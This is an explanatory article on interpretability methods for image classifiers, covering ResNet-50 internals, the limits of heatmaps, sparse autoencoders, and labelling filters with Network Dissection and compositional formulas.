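# Making vision models and their training data transparent by explaining latent representations in words and images

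## What is hidden in a vision model and its training data

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tench", "golf ball" or "church". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights, or parameters) are set during training. The developer runs labelled images through the network, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights a little each time so that the right class scores higher. Nobody specifies what the network should look for in a church. The numbers the network computes between the picture and the scores are its latent representation, and they come with no explanation of what they mean. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels have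 functions that engineers chose.

Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the missing documentation afterwards. Some attach words and example images to parts of a model's representation, then use them to look for faults in the model and bias in its training images.

### One image through a ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is a convenient example because it is small by present standards, its weights are public, and researchers have tried many explanation methods on it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on 1.28 million ImageNet images sorted into 1,000 classes. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists a downloadable copy with 25,557,032 parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 80.858%, meaning that the correct class gets the highest score for about four in five ImageNet test images. The design is also used for tasks far from ImageNet's.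 *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), for example, applies it to images of the Andromeda galaxy.

The software first shrinks and crops the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so 150,528 numbers go in. The first layer is convolutional and has 64 filters. A filter at this layer is a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The software lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the block two pixels along and repeats, until it has covered the image. Leaving out some rescaling, filter K turns image I into a grid of values A:

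A(i, j) = Σ K(m, n, c) · I(2i + m, 2j + n, c), summed over rows m, columns n and colours c.

This grid, 112 by 112 at the first layer, is the filter's activation map. Its values are high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Because the filter applies the same weights across the whole picture, the pattern's position hardly matters. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a filter specialised in circles, which detects them wherever they occur.

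Later layers do the same to activation maps instead of pixels. These layers form 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and each block adds its result to its own input. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this addition, called a skip connection, because very deep networks trained badly without it. Through the network, the activation maps get smaller and the number of filters increases.

| Stage | Blocks | Grid | Activation maps |
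|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | – | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second stage | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Third stage | 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Fourth stage | 6 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Last stage | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

By the last block the picture has become 2,048 activation maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell sits over a square 32 pixels wide, though its value depends on a wider area, since every 3 × 3 convolution on the way draws in neighbours. Average pooling then replaces each map by its mean. That leaves 2,048 numbers, one per filter, and throws away where in the image the filter responded. The final layer turns these into class scores. If a_k is the mean of map k, the score of class c is

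s_c = b_c + Σ w_ck · a_k, summed over the 2,048 filters,

where the w's are weights and b_c is a constant. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(s_c) by the sum of the exponentials of all 1,000 scores.

The score for "church" is a weighted sum of 2,048 averages. Explanation methods often start at the last block because knowing what each filter there responds to would explain much of a decision.

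The weights are all open to inspection, but they do not supply that knowledge. In the first layer, a filter's 147 weights apply to colours, so one can print them as a small tile and perhaps see a stripe or an edge. A filter at the end of the last block has 512 weights, and each sets how much to take from the map of another filter that has no description either. Each of those 512 filters in turn has 4,608 weights, also on inputs without descriptions.

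A filter may have more than one meaning. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, report that a filter in a high layer usually mixes several patterns, so both the head and the tail of an object may activate it. Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, built LaViSE, a method that generates words for filters, and got very poor results when they used one filter's activations alone. They suspect that many filters capture a visual feature jointly. In this literature, a concept is a visual property that a person can name, such as "grass" or "striped", and training does nothing to make filters and concepts correspond one to one. The neutral word "unit" therefore refers to whatever part of the representation someone sets out to explain, whether a filter, a combination of filters or a component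 of a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### What a heatmap leaves to guesswork

The most familiar kind of explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the parts of one image that mattered most to one class score rather than explaining the model's filters. The simplest version is a gradient, which records how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer with the gradient of the score, which gives a coarse blob over the image. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps are crisp and attractive.

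A heatmap that covers a golf ball does not show whether the network responds to the dimples or the round outline, because both occupy the same pixels. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives this example and adds that the heatmaps missed the grass, which contributed somewhat to the score by the paper's own concept-based measure. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem with birds. Heatmaps for different species all tend to cover the head or upper body, so they look almost identical, and the viewer can only speculate whether the colour, texture or shape of a body part determined the prediction.

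*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people can tell from heatmaps what a network relies on. Crowd workers saw heatmaps for pictures with a caption written into them and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they rated themselves very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This was one experiment with a few kinds of heatmap, but the confidence result is more worrying than the low accuracy because it suggests that users will not notice when a heatmap has misled them.

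A heatmap is also local, as *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) stresses. It concerns one decision about one image and does not show how the network encodes things in general. These problems were still open in October 2026, when Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, in *ConEx*, gave the missing link between pixels and concepts as their reason for combining the two.

A heatmap may not mark the pixels that matter to a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several heatmap methods in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they trained a network until it had memorised shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. A heatmap that explains the network should change in both cases. Those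 from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Those from guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained model.

That result has not held up as a list of good and bad methods, though researchers often cite it as one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the tasks so that an image holds several objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two flaws in the weight-scrambling test itself. Its similarity measure favors noisy maps, since two unrelated random maps count as very different and so "pass". Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the strong activations of the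 lower ones in place, so a faithful map should partly survive. When they instead blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in class probability, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient.

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) kept that principle and repaired the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions averages out the noise. The other drops the similarity measure and instead measures how much more disordered a heatmap becomes once the whole network is random. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method consistently scored best, and the researchers concluded that all of them fall short in absolute terms. Tests that blur or delete pixels are not neutral either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*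 (2026) notes that they depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them and which class's confidence the tester tracks. A heatmap therefore shows only approximately which parts of an image mattered to the model, and it does not show what the model recognised there.

### The model and the dataset

Zhang and Zhu describe a convolutional network that researchers had trained to recognise attributes of faces, including lipstick. When the researchers masked the mouth in a photograph or pasted another mouth over it, the lipstick score barely changed. The network was relying on other parts of the face, such as the eyes, which correlated with lipstick in the training photographs. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the class in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision. Test accuracy does not expose a shortcut when the same correlation holds in the test photographs.

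Both the model and its training dataset are opaque. Understanding the model means finding out which concepts it has learned and which of those it uses. A network can encode a concept that has no influence on a given decision. Understanding the dataset means finding out what its images contain and which features occur together. Made-up eyes accompany lipstick in the photographs, and would do so even if nobody had trained a network on them. The score depends on the eyes because of what this particular network learned; a second network trained on the same photographs might have learned to use the mouth instead. Dreyer and colleagues also ask where in the training data a piece of learned knowledge comes from.

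Finding out what a large image collection contains is hard because labels cover only what someone chose to record. An ImageNet label of "golf ball" leaves out the lawn, the hand and the flagstick, and most photographs on the internet have no labels at all. A trained model can help because its filters respond to their patterns in any picture, labeled or not. Once the filters have names, an analyst can run two groups of images through the network, compare how strongly each filter responds to each group, and describe in words how the groups differ. Yang and colleagues used their named filters to compare images of men and women in existing datasets. They also collected roughly 80,000 Facebook photographs from politicians who ran in the 2018 US election, recording each politician's gender and party but not what the pictures showed.

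A network used to inspect a dataset detects only the patterns that its own training made useful, so a weak response does not prove that something is absent from the images. Misnaming a filter also leads directly to a wrong claim about the dataset.

### Two senses of "black box"

People call neural networks black boxes for two largely unrelated reasons. Zhang and Zhu mean that the internals are unintelligible. ResNet-50 is a black box in this sense, even though anyone can download it and inspect every weight. Yang and colleagues also use the term for models whose original training data, or any information about the training, is unavailable to outsiders. A commercial service that takes a picture and returns a label withholds the weights too.

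Unintelligible internals need a method of explanation, and publishing more numbers does not help. Withheld weights or data require access, which only the owner can ultimately grant, whether by choice or because a law requires it. Some methods partly avoid this need. LaViSE, for example, needs the model's activations but not its training images, and names the model's features using a different, annotated collection.

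### Names with pictures behind them

An explanation is semantic if it names a concept, for instance by labeling a filter "grass". It is visually grounded if it also shows the images behind the name and the regions of those images that drove the response. Without the name, viewers have to work out the concept themselves, as they do with a heatmap. The images let them check the name, since a filter labeled "grass" may respond to anything green, including billiard tables. Dreyer and colleagues make this check possible by linking each unit to the images that activate it most, cropped to the relevant part.

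A fluent explanation may not be true of the model. Some earlier systems learned to justify their classifications by imitating justifications that people had written. Yang and colleagues object that those texts record what the annotators thought, so different networks would yield the same explanation. The same objection was made to pixel-based explanations in the 2018 sanity checks.

An auditor first chooses which layers and units to explain, within the limits of their access to the model. They then name those units, usually with a probe dataset, a set of images used to find out what each unit responds to. They test the names before using them, because a wrong name would cause errors in every later step. Using the names that pass, the auditor measures which concepts the model's decisions depend on, and checks the image collection for concepts that are over-represented or appear together. If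 the two findings match, there is probably a shortcut to confirm. For example, the model's score for "golf ball" may depend on grass, and golf balls in the dataset may nearly always lie on grass. The developer can then repair the data or the model, after which the auditor repeats the measurements and reports the names, the images they were based on and the tests they passed.

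## Choosing the access, the layer and the units to explain

### Four levels of access

What an auditor can explain depends on the access the model's owner gives. At a minimum, the auditor can submit pictures and get back class scores, or just a label. With scores, the auditor can alter a picture and see whether the score changes, as the researchers did when they masked the mouth in the lipstick photographs. The auditor can also use outputs to test a suspected shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, and ran them through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Ox" was among the five highest-scoring classes for over half of them. But they knew to try palm trees because they had already looked at the network's filters, while an auditor with outputs alone has to guess which shortcuts to test.

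An auditor with access to activations can start without a specific suspicion. They run a probe dataset through the model, collect the images that activate each filter most strongly, and look for what those images have in common. The model's owner could provide activations through an interface and keep the weights private, but the auditor would then have to trust that the activations come from the model in use.

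An auditor who has the weights can run the model and read its outputs and activations. The auditor can also compute gradients and other backward passes, which trace a class score back to the filters that contributed to it. Dreyer and colleagues use such relevance scores to find which filters matter to a class. The auditor can also intervene by setting a filter to zero or by scrambling the weights as a control.

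Access to the training data is separate from access to the model. An auditor who has the data can find the photographs from which the model learned a concept. Otherwise, the top-activating images have to come from another collection, and a filter that responds to watermarks will look meaningless if none of those images has one. An auditor may also have the data but no model. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) analyses image collections through CLIP, a public vision-language model that places images and texts in one space so that software can compute their similarity. This method requires the images and their class labels, but not a classifier trained on them.

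### The layer

Most work on naming focuses on the final layers of a network. Yang and colleagues measured what an auditor loses by naming filters in earlier layers. They trained LaViSE, their word-generating method, separately on four layers of a ResNet-50, using Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. For each filter, they took the most activating images and counted an object as a correct answer if the intersection of its annotated region and the strongly activated region was at least 4% of their union. Recall is the share of these correct answers that appear among LaViSE's top words.

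| PyTorch's name | Stage of the network | Filters | Recall, top 5 words | Recall, top 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4 | last | 2,048 | 0.226 | 0.373 |
| layer3 | fourth | 1,024 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| layer2 | third | 512 | 0.086 | 0.181 |
| layer1 | second | 256 | 0.042 | 0.092 |

A network with random weights, which has learned nothing that could be named, scored 0.034 on the top-20 measure. The earliest of the four layers scored only slightly higher.

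Early filters respond to edges, colours and fine textures. There are few words for these features, and they appear on many kinds of objects. A filter for edges at one angle will fire on fences, trouser legs and table tops, so which objects activate it is mostly coincidental. The scoring probably exaggerates the problem, since Visual Genome's annotations are objects and a correct answer such as "diagonal edge" would score zero. But the scoring doesn't fully explain it, because human raters, who also accepted synonyms, approved LaViSE's first word for 46% of the filters they judged in layer4 and 26% in layer3.

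In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) extracted representations from the last layer before the classifier in 1,697 public vision models. They argue that early layers hold features tied to the geometry of the picture, and that deeper layers gradually drop these in favour of what the task requires. At the last layer before the classifier, the representation has lost most of the geometry but has not yet been reduced to class scores. In a ResNet-50, this layer also feeds the class scores directly.

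Earlier layers are still useful for finding out which simpler concepts a named filter relies on. Dreyer and colleagues traced the "Ox" score to a filter that seemed to encode long fur, and found that this filter relied on a grass concept one layer below. The filter was responding to long-furred animals on green grass, so an auditor who stopped at the name "long fur" would have missed the background.

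### Single filters, and why they mix concepts

A single filter is the obvious unit to explain. It already exists in the model, so it requires no further training, and the auditor can switch it off to see what changes. But many filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

One explanation for why a filter responds to unrelated features is that the layer has fewer filters than there are useful features. Suppose a layer has two filters, and three features are useful for the task: grass, stripes and wheels. Training might lead the two filters to respond with (1, 0) to grass, (0, 1) to stripes and (0.6, 0.8) to wheels. The second filter then responds strongly to both stripes and wheels, and its top-activating images show both. Later layers can still tell stripes from wheels because they use the responses of both filters. This fails when features appear together.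 A picture with grass and stripes gives (1, 1), which resembles the response to a strong wheel feature. If the features rarely occur together, this confusion has little effect on the network's performance.

This is the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = Σ a_j · f_j, summed over m features,

where x is the vector of a layer's activations, each f_j is a feature's direction in that space and most of the strengths a_j are zero for any given input. The number of features m is much larger than the number of entries in x.

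It remains a hypothesis, but comparisons between networks fit it. Dreyer and colleagues found more polysemantic filters in ResNet-18, a narrower relative of ResNet-50, and more duplicates in the larger ResNet-101. Vision transformers had less clear units than ResNets. They suggest this is because ResNets pass activations through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a high value goes with one specific pattern. Transformers often lack that step, which makes it easier for signals to overlap. Developers can also influence how clear the units are during training. When Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty on activations, units became clearer and less polysemantic, with fewer duplicates.

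### Measuring how clear a unit is

Those comparisons require a number for clarity. Dreyer and colleagues feed a unit's cropped top-activating images to a model such as CLIP, which turns image i into a vector v_i. Clarity is the average similarity over all pairs of the n images:

clarity = 1 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(v_i, v_j), summed over all i ≠ j.

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To measure polysemanticity, a clustering program splits the images into two groups. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the vectors in each group, then

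polysemanticity = 1 − cos(S₁, S₂).

If a unit's top four images are two of lawns at (1, 0) and two of zebras at (0, 1), two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so clarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The group sums are (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose cosine is 0, so polysemanticity is 1. If two golf courses at (0.8, 0.6) replace the zebras, the four pairs have similarity 0.8 instead of 0, so clarity rises to 0.87 and polysemanticity falls to 0.2.

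Polysemanticity and clarity need to be read together, because a unit with no discernible meaning can also get a polysemanticity of 1. This happens when its four images have nothing in common and their embeddings are all at right angles to each other. The unit's clarity of 0 distinguishes it from the unit for lawns and zebras.

To compare the measures with human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Correlations between computed scores and human ratings exceeded 0.74, and scores from newer, stronger CLIP models matched human ratings more closely. When participants had to pick the odd concept out of three, the computed measures often outperformed them. This may be weak evidence for the measures because, as the researchers note, these workers benefit from finishing quickly. Both scores also use only a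 unit's top-activating images, so a filter whose top nine images all show tidy lawns may still respond moderately to many other things.

Other researchers directly test how well people understand a unit. In the protocol described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it. The unit's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that a study using this protocol on 80 units from each of nine models concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. However, Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a ResNet-50 with more extensive training, so capability and interpretability may be related among versions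 of one design but not across designs.

### Directions and invertible networks

If the network spreads a concept over several filters, the auditor can explain a linear direction instead of a single filter. A linear direction is a list of weights, one per filter, and its response to an image is the weighted sum of the filters' responses. In the toy layer, the direction (0.6, 0.8) responds fully to wheels, but it also gives 0.6 for grass and 0.8 for stripes.

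There are infinitely many directions, and most are of no use. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) review the early evidence in *Making Sense of CNNs*. One group found meaning in random directions as well as in single neurons. Another rotated the space so that every axis became a mixture of neurons, and found the new axes less interpretable than the neurons. This makes single filters better than an arbitrary mixture, but a well-chosen mixture could be better still. Directions therefore suit an auditor who already has a concept in mind and example images from which to compute the direction's weights.

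Esser, Rombach and Ommer proposed a more flexible recombination in 2020. They trained an invertible (reversible) network to translate a representation into groups of numbers called factors, with one factor per concept. The user defines each concept with pairs of images. For "smiling", both people in a pair smile or neither does. Training then makes the "smiling" factor similar within each pair. Because the translation loses no information, an analyst can change one factor, translate back and see how the model's output changes.

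Their follow-up, *Making Sense of CNNs*, also deals with what a representation leaves out. A classifier discards details irrelevant to its task, so many different pictures share one representation. Rombach and colleagues trained a second invertible network to supply plausible versions of the missing details and rendered the results as images. Whatever stays constant across these images is information the model kept. The method is an attractive way to find out what a model ignores, but users still have to specify the concepts in advance, and in an audit they are often looking for concepts that nobody thought to specify.

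### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without needing a list of concepts. It is a small network that converts an activation vector x into a longer vector h, in which most entries are zero, and is trained to reconstruct x from h.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each entry.
2. A ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. The result is h = ReLU(W_enc · x + b), and each entry of h is the activation of one feature.
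3. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds everything up, giving the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec · h.
4. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ. In the toy layer, one unit of "wheel" reconstructs the vector (0.6, 0.8) perfectly, and so does 0.6 of "grass" plus 0.8 of "stripes". The activations sum to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so training favours "wheel". Some newer designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. TopK, for instance, keeps only the k largest activations.

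In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim's loss formula puts the sparsity penalty on the input z instead of the feature activations f(z). This must be a slip. The input does not depend on the autoencoder's weights, so penalizing it would not affect training, and nothing would make the features sparse. Korznikov and colleagues give the usual form, which penalizes the features.

Choi and Lim, for example, take activations from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP vision transformer, which represents a picture as 257 vectors, one for each of 256 patches and one for the whole image. Each vector has 1,024 entries. The autoencoder expands each vector 32-fold, to 32,768 features, with λ set to 0.00008. Training took five passes over ImageNet on a single graphics card, or about 22 hours at their reported speed, not counting the CLIP computations.

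They then discarded most of the features. Some never activated above 0.5, and Choi and Lim saw no clear concept below that level. Others activated on too many images to be meaningful. That left 3,103 features, about a tenth. They also report that unrelated concepts sometimes activated the same feature, a problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. The autoencoder ran on CLIP, so these are CLIP's features. They can be used to describe a dataset, but to explain a target model, the auditor has to train an autoencoder on that model's activations.

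### How far to trust the features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* calls sparse autoencoders the dominant remedy for polysemantic neurons and uses them for that reason. There is less evidence than this suggests that they produce clearer units than neurons in vision models. Choi and Lim showed that individual autoencoder features could detect annotated objects, textures and facial attributes better than captioning models, which is encouraging, but they did not run the same test on CLIP's own neurons.

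Retraining an autoencoder on the same data can also produce different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features of two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, a widely used image model, the average was about 0.5. They interpreted this as half the concepts reappearing and half being new, though the same average could arise if every feature had only a partial match. Older ways of decomposing activations, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

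They restricted each feature's direction to a weighted average of real activations and reported that this made results consistent across runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that the restriction was the reason. In the original experiments, every run of the new method started from the same directions, while each ordinary autoencoder started from random ones. Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between runs on Fel and colleagues' public example, which uses DINOv2 activations from rabbit pictures. The distance was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for the restricted ones, and 0.068 for ordinary ones given the shared start.

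This evidence suggests that the restriction itself made the runs agree less. The test covered one class of images and one group of settings, so it does not settle whether the method is useful in general. The objection to the original comparison is still sound, because two runs that start with identical directions may end with similar ones because of that shared start rather than the data. An auditor who fixes the starting point therefore gets a repeatable list of features without learning whether the list reflects the model.

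Research on language models, where sparse autoencoders are more common, has produced similar results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them when trained from different seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful decomposition, not as the list of features the model truly uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. Features that recurred across seeds carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect and lay within regions of the activation space that did recur, so different runs seem to divide the same regions into different features.

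Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the features that autoencoders find are real. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a problem for audits, because a watermark or a ruler may appear in only a small fraction of the images and still determine how the model classifies them.

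They also trained autoencoders on language models while holding some components at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. When the researchers used features to edit the model's behaviour, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The constraint was slightly looser than "random" suggests, since in the mildest version a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point and the encoder trained freely. Even so, a high interpretability score does not establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, and there is little reason to expect such scores to be more reliable in vision.

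For a convolutional network, it makes sense to start by computing the clarity of the filters in the last block. Clear filters can be named directly, which avoids relying on a second network that may also be unreliable. Sparse autoencoders are more attractive for vision transformers and for layers where most filters are unclear. The clarity measure also applies to autoencoder features, so an auditor can check whether they are clearer than the model's own neurons. Because the features from a single training run may depend heavily on the random seed, it is safer to train several autoencoders with different seeds, keep the features that recur, and run the same tests on a partly random autoencoder for comparison.

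## Naming filters from annotated images

Naming the filters in a layer of 2,048 by looking at their top-activating images takes a long time, and two people may choose different names for the same filter. The first automatic methods used images in which people had already marked where the grass, wheels and stripes were. If a filter is active mostly on pixels that someone marked as grass, "grass" is a reasonable label.

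Network Dissection picks the best-fitting concept from a fixed list, and LaViSE trains a second network to translate activations into words. Both are now mainly of historical interest because models have replaced annotators. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a model that outlines any object the user lists, and *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to write free-form descriptions. The older methods are still worth understanding in detail because later work kept their scores and several of their problems.

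### Network Dissection

For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first needed images with many kinds of concept marked in them. No single collection had enough, so they merged five into one called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled".

| Kind of concept | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
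| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, gives a total of 1,197 classes. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words count under more than one kind. Most annotations outline the concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

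To label filter k, the software goes through these steps:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the filter's activation map.
2. It finds the threshold T_k that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid cells with weighted averages of the nearest ones.
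4. It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels are the active region M_k.
5. For each concept c, it compares the active region with the annotated mask L_c, using the intersection over union (IoU).
6. It labels the filter with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|, with both sums over the images.

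Suppose someone has marked 400 pixels of one image as lawn, the filter is active on 300 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both regions. The union is 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 100/600, or about 0.17, well above the cutoff. If a second image has another 400 pixels of lawn and the filter is not active anywhere in it, the overlap stays at 100 but the union grows to 1,000, and the IoU drops to 0.10. A filter's score therefore falls both when it is active outside lawns and when it misses lawns. The sums leave out images that have no annotation of the concept's kind, since an image without object labels may still contain a car.

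A cutoff of 0.04 seems lenient, and it is more lenient for some concepts than for others. A filter's active region covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, however common the concept is. If grey covered a fifth of all pixels, a filter active only on grey could score at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, so it would not get the label. A filter can pass the cutoff for a small object with a much looser match. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change how many filters get a label but leave the ranking of networks about the same. That is enough for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who needs one particular label to be right.

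Network Dissection used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check its labels for filters in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. For each filter, raters looked at 15 images with the active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of phrases written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only filters for which raters had already accepted a human description (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they leave out the filters that would be hardest to name.

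Some disagreements were about what kind of thing a filter detects. One filter got the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the same pictures, but only "horizontal lines" implies that the filter would also respond to a staircase or blinds.

### Comparing networks by their labels

Bau and colleagues used an automatic score to measure how much easier single filters are to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them. When they mixed the outputs of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because a later layer can undo the rotation so that the network classifies exactly as well as before.

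They also compared AlexNets trained on different tasks. One had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, and almost none of its filters matched a colour. This is a good sign for the method, because a network that never received colour as input cannot detect it.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Networks trained on photographs of places had more labelled filters than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene contains many objects, which makes object detectors useful. But Broden's vocabulary may favour these networks. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that its labels suit models of places better than ImageNet models, whose later filters often need animal species names to describe them. An ImageNet filter that clearly detects one breed of dog could therefore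 score badly.

### A closed vocabulary

Network Dissection can only return words that are in its probe dataset. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for a missing concept will score poorly. If the score falls below the cutoff, the filter goes unlabelled, which does little harm. A plausible wrong label is worse. Working with ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden, La Rosa and Gilpin found a filter that seemed to respond to shop windows but received labels such as "trade name" and "brand name", because the dataset had no class for shop windows. When they added the missing concepts to their list and used a segmentation model to outline them, the explanation included the new words and the IoU rose.

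A wrong label can also score highly. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K's photographs of rooms and streets to probe a ResNet-50 trained only to tell bird species apart. The best matches for the highest activations included two concepts irrelevant to classifying birds: "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The average IoU was 0.052.

Part of the problem is that these methods set their thresholds relative to the probe dataset. Every filter has a top 0.5% of activations in any collection of images, even one that contains nothing the filter was trained to detect. If pool tables produce the strongest of these weak responses, the filter's active region will closely match the pool tables in the images. An auditor can catch this by comparing the filter's activations on the probe images with those on images from the model's own domain. If the filter responds far more strongly to birds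 than to any pool table, the "pool table" label results from the choice of probe dataset.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found more generally that different probe datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model. They also found that the concepts in a probe dataset are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, if a network learns to recognise bedrooms more easily than pillows, it probably doesn't rely on pillows to recognise bedrooms.

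The annotations are also a practical obstacle, because someone has to outline every instance of every concept, and few image collections have such masks. A later version of Network Dissection took the masks from a trained segmentation model instead, as *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) notes, but that model had its own fixed list of concepts. The method also requires a map of where each unit responds. When Oikarinen and colleagues applied it to vision transformer units that have only one value per image, they had to copy that value into every position. The labels' average correlation with the units' activations was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for a ResNet-50, though the researchers warn that the method was not meant to be used this way.

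### Formulas in place of words

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the annotations and the IoU but allowed a label to be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The mask of a formula follows from the masks of its parts. OR takes the pixels in either mask, AND takes those in both, and NOT takes those outside a mask.

In the earlier lawn example, the filter was active on 300 pixels, of which 100 were lawn. Suppose another 150 of the active pixels lie on billiard tables, which cover 200 pixels in total. The formula "lawn OR billiard table" has a mask of 600 pixels, 250 of which overlap with the filter's active pixels. Its IoU is 250/650, or 0.38, compared with 0.17 for "lawn" alone.

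There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The software scores all the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every concept in the list, scores the results, and keeps the ten best, and it repeats these steps until the formulas reach the maximum length.

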